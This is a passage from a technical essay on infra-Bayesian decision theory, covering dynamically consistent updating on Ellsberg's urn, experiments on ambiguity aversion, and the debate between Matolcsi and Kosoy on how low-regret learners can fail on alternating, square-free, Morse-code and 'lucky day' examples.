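Minimax regret also reduces to the worst-case rule when offsets are allowed. If each distribution has an offset of 1 minus the best expected payoff available under it, an option's value under that distribution is 1 minus its regret. The option with the highest worst-case value therefore has the smallest maximum regret. The offsets depend on the available options and their payoffs, which is why Kosoy's version of this reduction lets hypotheses depend on the loss function.

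Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule first, in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), describing it as an ordering of policies, without a-measures. Kosoy acknowledged this to Filan in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. She and Appel added the mathematical form and, more importantly, the connection to reinforcement learning. Kosoy has also doubted whether the theory's guarantees require a good update rule, and considers good learning algorithms more important in practice.

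### What consistency costs

The update depends on g, so an agent's beliefs after an observation depend on what it would have gained had something else happened. Suppose yellow pays nothing and everything else stays the same. The agent then plans to choose red, because a bet on black alone has a worst case of 0, and it still chooses red after "not yellow". When yellow paid 1, it chose black. The agent has seen the same thing in both cases and has the same options left, but it acts differently because of a payoff it can no longer receive. If yellow pays y, where y is between 0 and 1, the worst case in advance is 2y/3 for black and 1/3 for red, so the choice flips at y = 1/2.

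The updated beliefs can look strange because they don't follow from the evidence "not yellow" alone. With yellow paying 1, the updated agent values every option as if it were a Bayesian certain that the urn had held no yellow balls, giving red a probability of 1/3 and black 2/3. With yellow paying 0, it values every option as if the ball were certainly red. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that when the lost branch would have given the best possible result, their rule amounts, in cases like this one, to keeping only the distributions that made the observation most likely. With yellow paying 1, the rule therefore keeps only the urn with no yellow balls, which makes "not yellow" certain.

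If yellow pays 1/2, no credal set can represent the result of the update. A bet that pays 1/2 on black and a bet that pays 1 on black both have an updated value of 1/2, but under a set of ordinary distributions, doubling every payoff would double the lowest expected payoff. Kosoy and Appel therefore needed a more general object than the credal set.

Updating a prior over laws also depends on g. After an observation, the agent multiplies each law's prior probability by V[1, g] − V[0, g], calculated under that law, and scales the results to add up to one. For a complete probability distribution, this difference is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes's rule. For other laws, it measures how much the payoff after the observation can still change V. If nothing the agent does can matter any more under a law, the difference is zero and the law drops out. Suppose the agent gives equal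 probability to the law for Ellsberg's urn and to a law under which the urn holds exactly 30 balls of each colour. If yellow pays 1, observing "not yellow" multiplies the probability of Ellsberg's law by 1 and that of the other law by 2/3, so Ellsberg's law rises to 60 per cent. If yellow pays 0, the factors are 1/3 and 2/3, and Ellsberg's law falls to 33 per cent.

Someone who thinks that beliefs should track evidence alone will find this hard to accept. An infra-Bayesian can reply that these numbers are meant to reproduce the best plan, not to be degrees of belief in that sense. The reply is reasonable, but it means nobody can tell from the numbers what such an agent believes about the urn without also knowing its preferences.

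Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003) avoids the problem by restricting which credal sets are allowed instead. The set must allow every combination of a probability it permits for "not yellow" with the colour probabilities it permits once yellow is excluded. Updating each distribution separately is then dynamically consistent, without counting lost payoffs. For Ellsberg's urn, this requirement means enlarging the set. One of its distributions makes "not yellow" certain, and another makes red certain once yellow is excluded, so the enlarged set must contain a distribution under which the ball is certainly red. Black is then worth 0 in advance and red 1/3, so the agent chooses red both before and after. The agent is consistent only because it ignores the fact that 60 of the 90 balls are not red. For this urn, the infra-Bayesian update seems the better compromise,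 since it keeps everything the agent knows.

### How people bet on unknown odds

Ellsberg tried his questions on colleagues. Later experimenters have used larger groups and real prizes, and found that people's responses vary a great deal. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice Puzzles*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2016) offered more than 3,000 Americans a chance to win $15 by drawing from one of two boxes. One held purple and orange balls in known proportions, starting at 50 of each, and the other held them in unknown proportions. The researchers adjusted the known proportions until each participant found the two boxes equally attractive. By this measure, 52 per cent of participants were averse to the unknown odds, 10 per cent were neutral, and 38 per cent preferred them.

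The aversion can also depend on whether people compare known and unknown odds. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995), Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked 141 students how much they would pay for a bet that won $100 if they correctly guessed the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. One bag held 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other held 100 red and black chips in an unknown mixture. Students who priced both bets offered $24.34 on average for the known bag and $14.85 for the unknown one. Among students who saw only one bag, the averages were $17.94 for the known bag and $18.42 for the unknown one.

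These prices don't fit the worst-case rule if the unknown bag may contain any mixture, because either guess then has a worst case of 0 and a player without a coin to toss should pay nothing. A narrower range of mixtures fits the first group better. If people pay in proportion to the chance of winning, $14.85 corresponds to a lowest chance of about 30 per cent. But a credal set can't easily explain why the aversion disappears when people don't see the known bag, since the contents of the unknown bag are just as uncertain then.

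*Ambiguity Attitudes* (2015), a survey by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen, finds that people avoid unknown odds mainly when a gain has a moderate or high probability. In experiments with unlikely gains, or with losses of moderate probability, people often prefer unknown odds. The worst-case rule doesn't allow for this preference. If the balls in an urn can be any of ten colours, in unknown proportions, any one colour may be missing, so a worst-case player who considers every mixture would rather have a known 1 per cent chance of winning than bet on a colour. The rule also favours known odds when the bet is about avoiding a loss.

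Knowledge of a subject matters too. In *Preference and Belief*, Chip Heath and Amos Tversky (1991) had people answer questions, state how confident they were, and then choose between betting on their answer and betting on a lottery with the same stated chance of winning. Where people felt knowledgeable, they tended to bet on their own judgement, although only the lottery had known odds. Hurwicz's rule could fit some of these findings with a different t for each kind of bet, but it would not explain them.

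No published experiment appears to have tested infra-Bayesianism as a model of how people learn. The closest evidence comes from *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, 2012), in which people bet on a three-colour urn and then chose again after learning something about the ball. The experiment compared dynamic consistency, which means keeping to one's earlier plan, with the principle that only outcomes that are still possible should matter. The infra-Bayesian update satisfies dynamic consistency by giving up the other principle. The subjects' choices agreed with that other principle more often than with dynamic consistency, so updating each distribution separately may describe people better, even though it leads them to abandon their plans.

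## A sequence too complex for the agent's hypotheses

An agent's low-regret guarantee holds only in worlds that fit its hypotheses. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how badly a learner can behave in other worlds, even when the right action is obvious.

In each round of the example, the agent chooses between two actions, one of which always gives a loss 1 higher than the other. It then observes a 0 or a 1, which its action doesn't influence. The agent's hypotheses are all bandit environments, where each observation is an independent draw with fixed probabilities. Its policy is to take the worse action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. After the first break in this pattern, it takes the better action forever.

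If the observations are fair coin tosses, the pattern survives k rounds with probability 1/2^k, so the agent takes the worse action only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times on average. With discounting, its regret is

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2)

which is about 0.02 for γ = 0.99 and 0.002 for γ = 0.999. A biased coin can raise the average number of worse actions only to about 2.2. The policy's regret therefore tends to zero under every hypothesis, and by the usual definition it learns the class. But if the real observations alternate, it takes the worse action in every round of its life.

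The alternating sequence is a *failure mode* of this policy, a history on which it behaves badly although its regret under every hypothesis is low. A little noise in the environment does not necessarily prevent this behavior, because a failure mode can cover many histories. Matolcsi's second policy takes the worse action whenever the numbers of 0s and 1s in the first n observations differ by at most √n and at most √n observations repeat the one before. After 10,000 rounds, this allows up to 100 repeats. A fair coin would produce about 5,000, so the policy still has low regret under every bandit hypothesis.

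Matolcsi admits that the example is contrived and that ordinary training might never produce an agent with such an odd habit, but he argues that low regret doesn't rule it out. The danger he sees comes from sequences that are natural and predictable in the real world but nearly impossible under all of the agent's hypotheses. He isn't worried about a random string matching a failure mode, because that would be very unlikely.

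A wider hypothesis class prevents this failure. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an environment with hidden states, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. Two alternating states are enough to produce 0, 1, 0, 1, so an agent that learns all such environments can't keep taking the worse action on that sequence. It can still do so on any sequence that a finite number of states cannot produce.

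### Why infra-bandits still allow it

Suppose the agent has infra-bandit laws instead, each of which only restricts the chance of a 1 to some interval, whichever action the agent takes. Observing a 1 now adds 10 to the agent's loss, and observing a 0 adds nothing. Taking the worse action still adds 1, and the policy is still to take it while the observations alternate.

Under a law that caps the chance of a 1 at 99 per cent, Murphy cannot keep the pattern going for long, because every second round needs a 1. The pattern lasts 2n rounds with probability at most 0.99^n. Even if Murphy prolongs it as much as he can, the agent takes the worse action at most 200 times on average. This loss is negligible if the agent's horizon is long enough.

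Under the law that leaves the chance of a 1 completely open, Murphy can make the observations alternate forever. The agent then loses an average of 6 per round, 5 from the 1s and 1 from taking the worse action. But Murphy can make the agent lose 10 per round by showing a 1 every time, so he has no reason to alternate. The failure mode therefore adds almost nothing to the worst-case loss under this law, or under laws with a cap between 99 and 100 per cent.

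A real environment isn't adversarial, and its observations may alternate. The agent then loses 6 per round when it could have lost 5. This violates none of its guarantees, because the only infra-bandit law true of a strictly alternating sequence is the completely open one, which guarantees only that the loss need not exceed 10.

The open law would rule out this failure mode if the mistake added enough loss, even though that law doesn't constrain the observations. For example, if the worse action added 6 instead of 1, Murphy could cause a loss of 11 per round by alternating, compared with 10 by always showing a 1. The failure mode would then have a regret of about 1 under the open law, so a good learner could not have it.

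### Laws with hidden states

To exclude cheaper mistakes, the agent needs laws that can describe patterns over time. An *infra-POMDP* is a POMDP with credal sets in place of single distributions. It consists of

- a set of states S, with a starting state s₀;
- a function b: S → O, which gives the observation that the agent sees in each state;
- a function T: S × A → □S, which gives a credal set of distributions over the next state for each state and action.

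A round works as in an infra-bandit, except that Murphy picks a distribution from T(s, a) for the next state s′. Murphy sees the state, but the agent sees only b(s′). If every credal set contains a single distribution, Murphy has nothing to choose and the law is an ordinary POMDP. If the credal sets depend only on the action, the law is an infra-bandit.

In an example from Gelb's series, a conservation group decides each year whether to protect a tiger population from poachers. With protection, the population dies out that year with probability 0.06. Without it, the probability depends on how well the tigers' habitats are connected, and is 0.2 at 25 per cent connectivity and 0.08 at 50 per cent. The group can't easily measure connectivity, which may change from year to year, so its law has only two states, "extant" and "extinct", which the group can observe. The law puts the yearly risk of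 extinction without protection anywhere between 0.08 and 0.2. The population has a 54 per cent chance of surviving for ten years with protection, and between 11 and 43 per cent without it, however connectivity changes within that range.

This law coarsens a more detailed description that has a separate state for each level of connectivity. Merging those states into one collects all their transition probabilities, along with their mixtures, in a single credal set, so the law allows whatever the tigers do.

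Kosoy proved that laws with finitely many hidden states are learnable if each law is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one, whatever Murphy does. The agent can then try things out and recover from its mistakes. The tiger law doesn't meet this condition, because an extinct population stays extinct. Kosoy has noted that when the agent can work out the state from the history, it only needs to be able to force a return to the starting state.

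*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, by Appel and Kosoy, extends a general theory of regret in bandits and reinforcement learning to agents that know only some laws of the world. Its learner acts on beliefs that it forms much as in Garrabrant induction, the betting-market method that Kosoy adapted for her 2017 forecaster.

### The square-free sequence

A whole number is *square-free* if no square larger than 1 divides it. Thus 6 and 10 are square-free, but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. Matolcsi's next test is the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else, which begins

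1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0

A short program can generate this sequence, but no finite-state environment can. If a finite-state environment produces a sequence with certainty, that sequence must eventually repeat with some period q. If the repeating part has a 1 at position n, it must also have a 1 at n + q, n + 2q, and so on. But the square of any prime that doesn't divide q divides one of these positions, so that position should have a 0. The repeating part therefore can't contain any 1s, which contradicts the fact that there are infinitely many square-free numbers. A finite-state environment that generates the sequence only by chance gives it a probability that shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer.

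An agent whose hypotheses are all finite-state POMDPs can therefore take the worse action throughout the square-free sequence and still have low regret under all of them. An agent with finite-state laws can do better, because a law can describe only part of the sequence. Matolcsi uses the law that the observation is 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and can be anything at every other position.

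The law needs only a clock that counts to 36 and starts again. Of the first 36 positions, nine are multiples of 4 and four are multiples of 9. Position 36 is in both groups, so the law makes twelve positions safe and leaves 24 open. Because position 36 is safe, the law returns to the same state at the end of each cycle whatever Murphy does, which satisfies Kosoy's weaker condition. In the real sequence, position 25 is the only one of these 24 open positions that has a 0.

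Let a 1 cost L and let the worse action add c. Under this law, an agent that always takes the better action has a worst-case loss of 2L/3 per round, because Murphy puts a 1 at every open position. Now suppose the agent takes the worse action for as long as the observations match the square-free sequence. Murphy can produce that sequence without breaking the law. Over the long run a fraction 6/π² of all whole numbers are square-free, or about 0.608, so the agent then loses 0.608L + c per round. For an agent with a long horizon, the regret of the failure mode is therefore at least about

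0.608L + c − 0.667L = c − 0.059L

If c is more than 0.059L, this regret is positive and doesn't shrink as the horizon grows. With L = 10 and c = 1, as before, Murphy gives up 0.59 per round in 1s and gains 1 from the trick, so the regret is 0.41. A policy that learns a class containing this law can't fail this way, so the agent has to prepare for the square-free sequence even though none of its hypotheses generates it.

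The same law is less effective against milder failure modes. Suppose the agent takes the worse action in only half of the rounds while it sees the square-free sequence. Murphy then gains 0.5 per round from the trick, less than the 0.59 it costs him, so the law allows this policy. In general, the agent's loss can't exceed the law's worst case by more than its regret, so for an agent with negligible regret the share of rounds y in which it takes the worse action must satisfy

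0.608L + cy ≤ 0.667L

With L = 10 and c = 1, y can be as high as 59 per cent. More detailed laws lower this limit:

| Positions the law makes safe | Length of clock | Share left open | Share left open minus 0.608 | Limit on worse action (L = 10, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.392 | 100% |
| Multiples of 4 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.142 | 100% |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 36 | 0.667 | 0.059 | 59% |
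| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 900 | 0.640 | 0.032 | 32% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 44,100 | 0.627 | 0.019 | 19% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25, 49 or 121 | 5,336,100 | 0.622 | 0.014 | 14% |

A class that contains every law of this kind rules out even the mildest persistent failure on this sequence once the horizon is long enough. But the clocks get longer much faster than the limit falls. An agent that already has the right law on a short list doesn't need to observe a full cycle, but one that has to find out which of 44,100 positions are safe would have to observe at least one, unless it could use a simpler law that relates the positions.

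### When a coarsening is good enough

Kosoy's case for laws relies on the hypothesis class containing some informative coarsening of the truth, and the square-free case suggests a way to measure how informative it must be. Let w be the lowest worst-case loss that any policy achieves under a true law, and v the lowest expected loss that any policy achieves in the real environment. A policy that learns the class ends up with a loss of at most about w in the real environment, so its regret there is at most about

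w − v

In the square-free case this gap is 0.059L. For the alternating sequence and the completely open law, it is L/2.

How good a coarsening is therefore depends on the agent's losses as well as on how accurately the law describes the world. A law can leave out any detail that doesn't affect the agent's loss without widening the gap. Two laws that leave the same number of observations open can give very different guarantees if one leaves open observations that lead to high losses and the other only those that lead to low losses. The gap also has to be small compared with the losses from mistakes the agent might make, since it limits the total of those losses. A gap of 0.59 rules out a mistake that adds 1 to the loss in every round, but not one that adds 1 every other round.

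According to Matolcsi, the main hope for the theory is that a fairly narrow class of laws might fit inside an agent and still approximate every environment the agent is likely to meet closely enough to exclude failure modes. He calls this promising, but doubts that anyone will be able to say precisely which environments an agent is likely to meet, or which classes of laws are realistic. He also suspects that the laws would have to be too detailed for any agent to hold, in which case infra-Bayesianism would face much the same difficulty as Bayesianism.

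Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and practical to compute with. Her first reason is that a version of Solomonoff's prior restricted to programs with limited resources almost works. It is intractable roughly because P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. She thinks an obstacle this intricate could easily disappear in some variation of the prior. Her second reason is that deep learning works across many fields using fairly simple algorithms. She expects this to have a mathematical explanation, probably in the form of such a prior. She also suggests that an agent could consider more hypotheses by representing them symbolically, as people do when they reason about an equation without working out all its consequences.

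The success of deep learning is good evidence that practical learners can pick up a wide range of regularities. It is weaker evidence that a learner can have low regret under every law in a rich class, which the square-free argument requires. A trained network can do well on nearly all the inputs it receives and still have failure modes, which matter even if nobody knows what they are.

The square-free sequence is also a convenient test, because a few short cycles account for most of its 0s, so a simple law comes close to it. An arbitrary environment may not have a coarsening this good. Matolcsi's argument shows that partial laws can exclude failures that complete finite-state hypotheses allow, and the size of the advantage depends on how much of the environment a manageable law can describe.

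### False promises in Morse code

An agent with a prior could aim for more than low regret under each hypothesis by following the policy that is best on average under the prior. In one simple setting, this prevents the original failure. Suppose all of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses agree that its actions don't affect the observations, and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence a positive probability. Then, whatever the agent has seen, replacing the worse action with the better one lowers its expected loss. A Bayes-optimal policy therefore never takes the worse action, even if the observations alternate or follow the square-free numbers.

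Optimality under a law doesn't give the same protection. If the agent's only law allows any sequence of observations, Murphy always shows a 1, so a policy that takes the worse action after every 0 is as good as any other.

The Bayesian also loses its protection once it thinks its actions might affect its observations. Matolcsi's example uses the same losses as before, 10 for observing a 1 and an extra 1 for taking the worse action. The observations don't depend on the agent's actions, but under some of its hypotheses, the worse action makes later 0s more likely. The agent experiments and finds no such effect. Then it notices that the observations spell out a message in Morse code. According to the message, the agent's actions have made no difference so far, but if it takes the worse action until round 1,000, it will get 1,000 rounds of 0s.

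The agent complies, but the 0s don't come. A new message apologises for the lie and promises 10,000 rounds of 0s if the agent takes the worse action until round 10,000. After each broken promise, another message makes a bigger one.

Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose that for every n, the prior gives a relatively high probability to the hypothesis that the messages will continue until round 10^n and that the promise will then come true. Suppose also that all other hypotheses make Morse code very unlikely. Each broken promise refutes one of these hypotheses but not the next, which predicted the same messages. Since almost nothing else explains the messages, the agent may give the next hypothesis a probability of at least 1/2.

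Matolcsi estimates roughly how long the agent will go on complying. At round t, the worse action costs 1 now and seems to offer at least an even chance of avoiding a loss of 10 at about round 10t. With discounting, the agent considers this worthwhile as long as

5γ^(9t) > 1

For γ close to 1, this holds until t is about 0.18/(1 − γ), or about round 1,800 when γ = 0.9999. Those rounds make up about 16 per cent of the total discounted weight, however close γ is to 1. An agent with a larger γ believes the promises for longer, so its regret in this environment does not tend to zero as γ tends to 1.

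No hypothesis in the example involves a trap. Under each one, the agent's actions have consequences for only a fixed number of rounds, so these consequences matter less as the horizon grows. The class can therefore be learnable, and if it is, the Bayes-optimal policies learn it. They fail here only because the class does not include the environment that repeatedly fails to produce the promised outcomes.

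An infra-Bayesian agent can fall for the same messages. Suppose its prior gives high probability to laws under which Murphy must send the messages and then keep his promise after round 10^n, and very low or zero probability to any other laws that require him to send Morse code. When the messages appear, the agent can reason that a Murphy with enough control to write them would have shown it only 1s, unless a law forced him to write them. So it takes the laws with the promise seriously and chooses the worse action. As with the alternating sequence, the laws that leave everything open guarantee so little reward that they don't count against complying.

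This prior is as contrived as the one in the copied-bits example, and a more natural prior might avoid the problem. Under a prior that favours simple hypotheses, there would be little reason for "the promise will come true if you take the worse action" to be more probable than "the reward will come if you take the better action". If the two are equally probable and offer the same reward, they cancel out, and the agent takes the better action because the worse one carries an extra loss of 1.

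Nobody has proved that a simplicity prior works this way for an agent that acts, and Matolcsi is unsure whether an agent that maximises expected utility using Solomonoff's prior would learn to take the better action. The theorem that normalised Solomonoff induction learns the even bits is encouraging, but it covers only prediction. An agent that weighs future rewards may act on a hypothesis it considers unlikely if that hypothesis predicts a large enough reward. Making the question precise would also require restricting the prior to hypotheses without traps, and Matolcsi doesn't know what a natural restriction would be.

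Matolcsi thinks a similar prior over laws, favouring those with short descriptions, might solve the problem, but points out that a simplicity prior might equally solve it for the Bayesian. The Morse-code case therefore gives no clear reason to prefer laws to complete hypotheses. At most, the square-free argument gives some extra hope for laws, because a class that happened to include a law describing the messages well, without the promise, would limit how much the agent could lose by believing them.

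## When unexplained things go well: the objection from pessimism

Near the end of *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi returns to the hot stove with a story about an infra-Bayesian agent that has learned that the stove always burns. It is raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, as it expects in a world where Murphy controls everything it has no model of. Then the rain stops. The agent takes this for a trick to make it touch the stove, so it keeps its hand away. Next it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than an unburnt hand, so Murphy can't have sent both just to cause a burn. The agent has no plan for such an unlikely situation, and it celebrates by touching the stove.

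A numerical example shows why low regret allows this. Suppose a burn adds 1 to the agent's loss, rain adds 0.5, and a day without a coin adds 0.6 more than a day with one. The agent sees the weather and checks its pocket before it decides about the stove.

| Day | Loss if it leaves the stove alone | Loss if it touches the stove |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, no coin | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Dry, no coin | 0.6 | 1.6 |
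| Rain, coin | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dry, coin | 0 | 1 |

The agent's law is that the stove always burns and anything else may happen. If the agent never touches the stove, Murphy can make it lose 1.1 a day, and no policy has a better worst case. Now suppose the agent touches the stove only on dry days with a coin. Murphy could cause a burn only by allowing such a day, which would reduce the agent's loss from 1.1 to 1, so he still sends rain and no coin. The policy therefore has zero regret. Touching the stove on every dry day would be a mistake under the law, because Murphy could stop the rain, withhold the coin and cause a loss of 1.6.

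The lucky day is consistent with the law, which allows any weather and any number of coins. But good luck lets the agent burn itself and still meet its guarantee, as dry weather did in the earlier stove example. If the agent loses an average of 0.3 a day from everything apart from the stove, the guarantee allows it to lose another 0.8 a day from burns. This failure is like those on the alternating and square-free sequences, except that ordinary good luck can cause it.

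Matolcsi calls his story somewhat unfair, because the problem arises only when no law in the class accounts for most of the good luck. If the agent also had the law that its pocket always contains a coin, the worst case without touching would fall to 0.5. Touching the stove on dry days would then let Murphy cause a loss of 1, so a good learner could not do it.

### Exploring or celebrating

Kosoy objected that if the agent touches the stove, it is exploring, not celebrating. Under some of its hypotheses touching the stove is sometimes good, and an agent that never tests such hypotheses can't learn. She added that the behaviour looks foolish because the example is a stove. People who played with chemicals may once have looked foolish too, and their work led to fertilisers, medicines and plastics.

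Matolcsi answered that his agent has finished exploring. It has burned its hand many times, which would normally be enough to guarantee that it leaves the stove alone, but a change in the weather removes that guarantee. The numbers above support him. Exploration can take up a shrinking share of a long life, whereas the celebrating agent touches the stove on every dry day with a coin, however many such days there are.

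Kosoy granted that low regret does not rule this out, but she doubted that a natural algorithm would do it. She has in mind an algorithm that occasionally picks a law that is plausible given the evidence and follows the best policy for it. Such an algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible law made that worthwhile. However, the celebrating policy ties for best under the stove law, so Kosoy proposed to consider only *robustly optimal* policies. These are the limits, as noise shrinks to zero, of policies that are best when the law includes some noise. If noise produces a dry day with a coin 1 per cent of the time, whatever Murphy chooses, celebrating adds 0.01 to the worst-case loss, so the best policy leaves the stove alone.

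She hoped to require a learner to converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law, but withdrew the idea because a vague law and a more detailed one can both be true and have no best policy in common. In her example, observing q brings a loss of 1, observing p brings none, and action b brings 0.1 more loss than action a. Under a vague law that allows anything to happen, "always a" is the only robustly optimal policy. But under a more detailed law, taking b after observing p might ensure another p, and avoiding a loss of 1 would justify the extra 0.1.

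A law under which actions never influence observations would exclude such links. But Kosoy guessed that her standard would be consistent for laws like this only if the agent could randomise without Murphy observing the result. Assuming this would damage the theory's treatment of predictors such as Omega. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich prior never fully learns that the stove always burns its hand. Touching the stove might always help in some way the agent has not yet tested, so it has to keep exploring. An agent could stop exploring if it had a perfect model, but then nothing would ever surprise it.

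This position is consistent, but it fits poorly with the example that motivated the theory. People who know that stoves burn avoid touching them even when the day is going well, and they don't need to explain the weather first. A law also separates the stove from the weather, but the guarantee adds the losses from both into one total, so good luck with the weather can offset burns. The theory's hypotheses therefore resemble what people know about stoves, but there is not yet a proof that an agent with such hypotheses will act on them as people do.

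### Putting a cap on bad luck

The best repair Matolcsi had heard of uses laws of the form "the stove always burns, and everything else costs at most c a day on average", for many values of c. Suppose everything else really costs m a day, and the agent touches the stove on a share y of its days. Under any of these laws that is true, an agent that leaves the stove alone loses at most c, so a good learner must satisfy

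m + y ≤ c + regret

If the class has caps at intervals of 0.05, one of the true caps lies within 0.05 of m. Once its regret is negligible, the agent then touches the stove on at most about 5 per cent of days, and it doesn't need to know what causes its good luck.

A law about an average must fix a period to average over, and this causes a difficulty. Call a day good if it is dry and brings a coin, and bad if it rains and there is no coin. A law might require at least one good day in every ten. Suppose good and bad days alternate in runs that double in length, starting with one good day and two bad ones, like the coin flips for which Laplace's rule gave bad predictions. Every law with a fixed period fails once a bad run is longer than that period, so the only law left is the one that puts no constraint on the rest of the world.

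Suppose the longest period in the agent's laws is 1,000 days. The agent leaves the stove alone until it has had more than 1,000 bad days in a row, and from then on touches it on every good day. Under the capped laws such a run can't happen, so the agent never touches the stove. Under the open law, Murphy gains nothing by sending good days. The policy therefore has zero regret under every law in the class. In the world of doubling runs, a bad run of 2,048 days begins on day 2,048, and the agent gets burned on each of the 4,096 good days that follow. Laws with longer periods only delay the burns. Even a class with every finite period allows a similar policy, in which an agent with a longer horizon waits longer.

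A cap on the discounted loss over the agent's whole life would hold despite the doubling runs. But the law would have to contain γ, and learnability requires each law to stay fixed while γ approaches 1. Matolcsi shows what would go wrong if laws could contain γ. An agent with discount factor γ has an effective lifespan of about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Under one such law, stoves burn the agent for half that many touches and afterwards turn things to gold. The only way to test this law is to spend half a lifespan touching stoves. That means 500 touches for γ = 0.999 and 500,000 for γ = 0.999999, and in both cases they take up about 39 per cent of the total discounted weight. If the law is false, the test is a disaster, and if it is true, an agent that skips the test misses a fortune. If the law instead fixed the number at 500, an agent with a long enough life could test it using only a small share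 of the total discounted weight.

Matolcsi saw no third way to define the average. A cap on the long-run average over an infinite life depends on neither γ nor a period, but it rules out no history. Any finite history could still be followed by enough good days to satisfy the cap, and because credal sets are closed, a law that allows every finite history also allows every infinite one.

A running cap, which applies to the average from the first day up to each later day, looks more promising. In the world of doubling runs, bad days never make up more than two thirds of the days so far, so a running cap of 0.74 always holds. Under that law the celebrating policy has substantial regret, because the cap allows Murphy to produce the long bad run that triggers the celebration and then benefit from the burns. However, the law needs a tally that can grow without limit, so Kosoy's theorem for laws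 with finitely many hidden states does not cover it. The law also leaves the agent some slack whenever the average keeps swinging. At best, then, the agent no longer needs a detailed explanation of good luck, but it still needs a law that is roughly right.

### Strokes and meteors

Early readers of the theory worried more generally that the worst case would dominate every decision. One pointed out that the worst case for a person is a stroke within the next few seconds, and nobody chooses plans by how well they would turn out if that happened.

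Kosoy replied that the agent applies the worst-case rule only within each law. A law in its prior can cap the chance of a stroke, and the agent would learn that law and plan accordingly. In her summary, the agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable". She compared this to logic, where a statement follows from a set of axioms only if it holds in every model of them. By preparing for the worst model of its laws, the agent secures every gain it can prove from them.

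The reply answers the charge that the agent must always act as if it were about to die. But "unknowable" has to mean "beyond the laws the agent can learn", and the coin in the pocket is unknowable in that sense to one agent and easy for another to predict. Strokes also raise the problem of traps, because an agent can't learn its risk of a fatal stroke by trial and error. The limit on that risk has to come from its prior or from what it sees happen to others.

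Another reader imagined a gambler at a row of slot machines who knows that a meteor might come through the ceiling. The reader wanted the gambler to ignore the meteor when choosing a machine. Appel answered that something like this happens automatically. Suppose the gambler assigns 95 per cent probability to the law that the machines behave normally and 5 per cent to a law under which anything can happen. If every action has the same worst case under the second law, that law adds the same amount to every action's score and cannot affect the choice. A law under which a "meteor of bliss" makes everything wonderful forever would not affect the choice either, for the same reason.

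The reader objected that a meteor would not make all actions equal, because a person about to die might still value pleasure or tearful goodbyes. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would then spend much of its time saying goodbye. Appel agreed, if the uncertainty about the meteor is entirely Knightian, but said that the prior changes the result. With losses chosen for illustration, the two cases look like this:

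| Plan | Loss if all is normal | Worst case if anything can happen | Average with weights of 95% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble all day | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.145 |
| Call parents, then gamble | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.140 |
| Say goodbyes all day | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

An agent whose only law allows the meteor compares the worst cases and spends the whole day saying goodbye. An agent with the prior calls its parents, which gives up little on a normal day, and then gambles. Appel gave the same example of a precaution that gives up so little that it is worth taking.

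This sensible behaviour depends on the 5 per cent. The meteor barely affects the agent's decisions if the agent assigns it a probability, but dominates them if the agent leaves it open inside its only law. The theory does not determine which parts of the agent's ignorance belong in the prior and which belong inside a law, so the agent's designer has to choose well.

### Whether the unknown is usually bad

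One commenter defended a milder pessimism, with two reasons to expect disappointment from whatever one has failed to model. Homes, cities and human bodies are already in an unusually good state, so random changes tend to make them worse. An agent that searches for the best plan also tends to pick plans whose value it has overestimated. But the commenter expected some good luck too, and described this in the theory's terms as believing that unknown laws constrain Murphy.

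This defence fails when outcomes are already worse than chance. On a test with five choices per question, random guessing scores 20 per cent. If a student's method scores 5 per cent, random interference will probably raise the score, but Murphy would lower it to zero. The commenter suggested a modified Murphy who pulls every outcome towards what randomness would produce. Nobody has worked out how this change would affect the theory's proofs. It would also lose the guarantee that is Kosoy's reason for using the worst case, since the real environment may be worse than random.

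Another reader feared that an agent that expects the worst would do terrible things, because even these would be better than what it expects. This usually doesn't follow. An agent that sees an unbroken chair can infer that some law keeps Murphy from breaking it, at least for now, and has no reason to break it itself. Things the agent can't observe are harder to deal with.

### When nothing counts as bad

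Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, developed a version of the theory in which hypotheses concern physical states and computations, including which computations the universe runs. The agent's utility depends on those computations. This version originally had an uncomfortable consequence called the *monotonicity principle*, that the agent can act only as if its utility function never gave a negative value to any event. In April 2023, Matolcsi argued that infra-Bayesianism in general leads to the same principle if one adds a moral assumption:

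The badness of torturing N perfect clones of a person in exactly the same way grows sublinearly with N.

"Sublinearly" means more slowly than in proportion. Matolcsi supports the assumption with a thought experiment about simulating a tortured person. Running the simulation on two computers does not seem twice as bad to him as running it on one, and a single computer might already compute every step twice to check for errors.

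He then offers the agent a bargain in which a child gets an ice cream if the agent creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years.

1. The agent assumes the worst about everything of which it has no information. It therefore acts as if the unobserved parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, held an enormous number of copies of every possible kind of suffering.
2. These include copies of the person it would create, tortured in exactly the same way. Because badness grows sublinearly, one more copy adds almost nothing.
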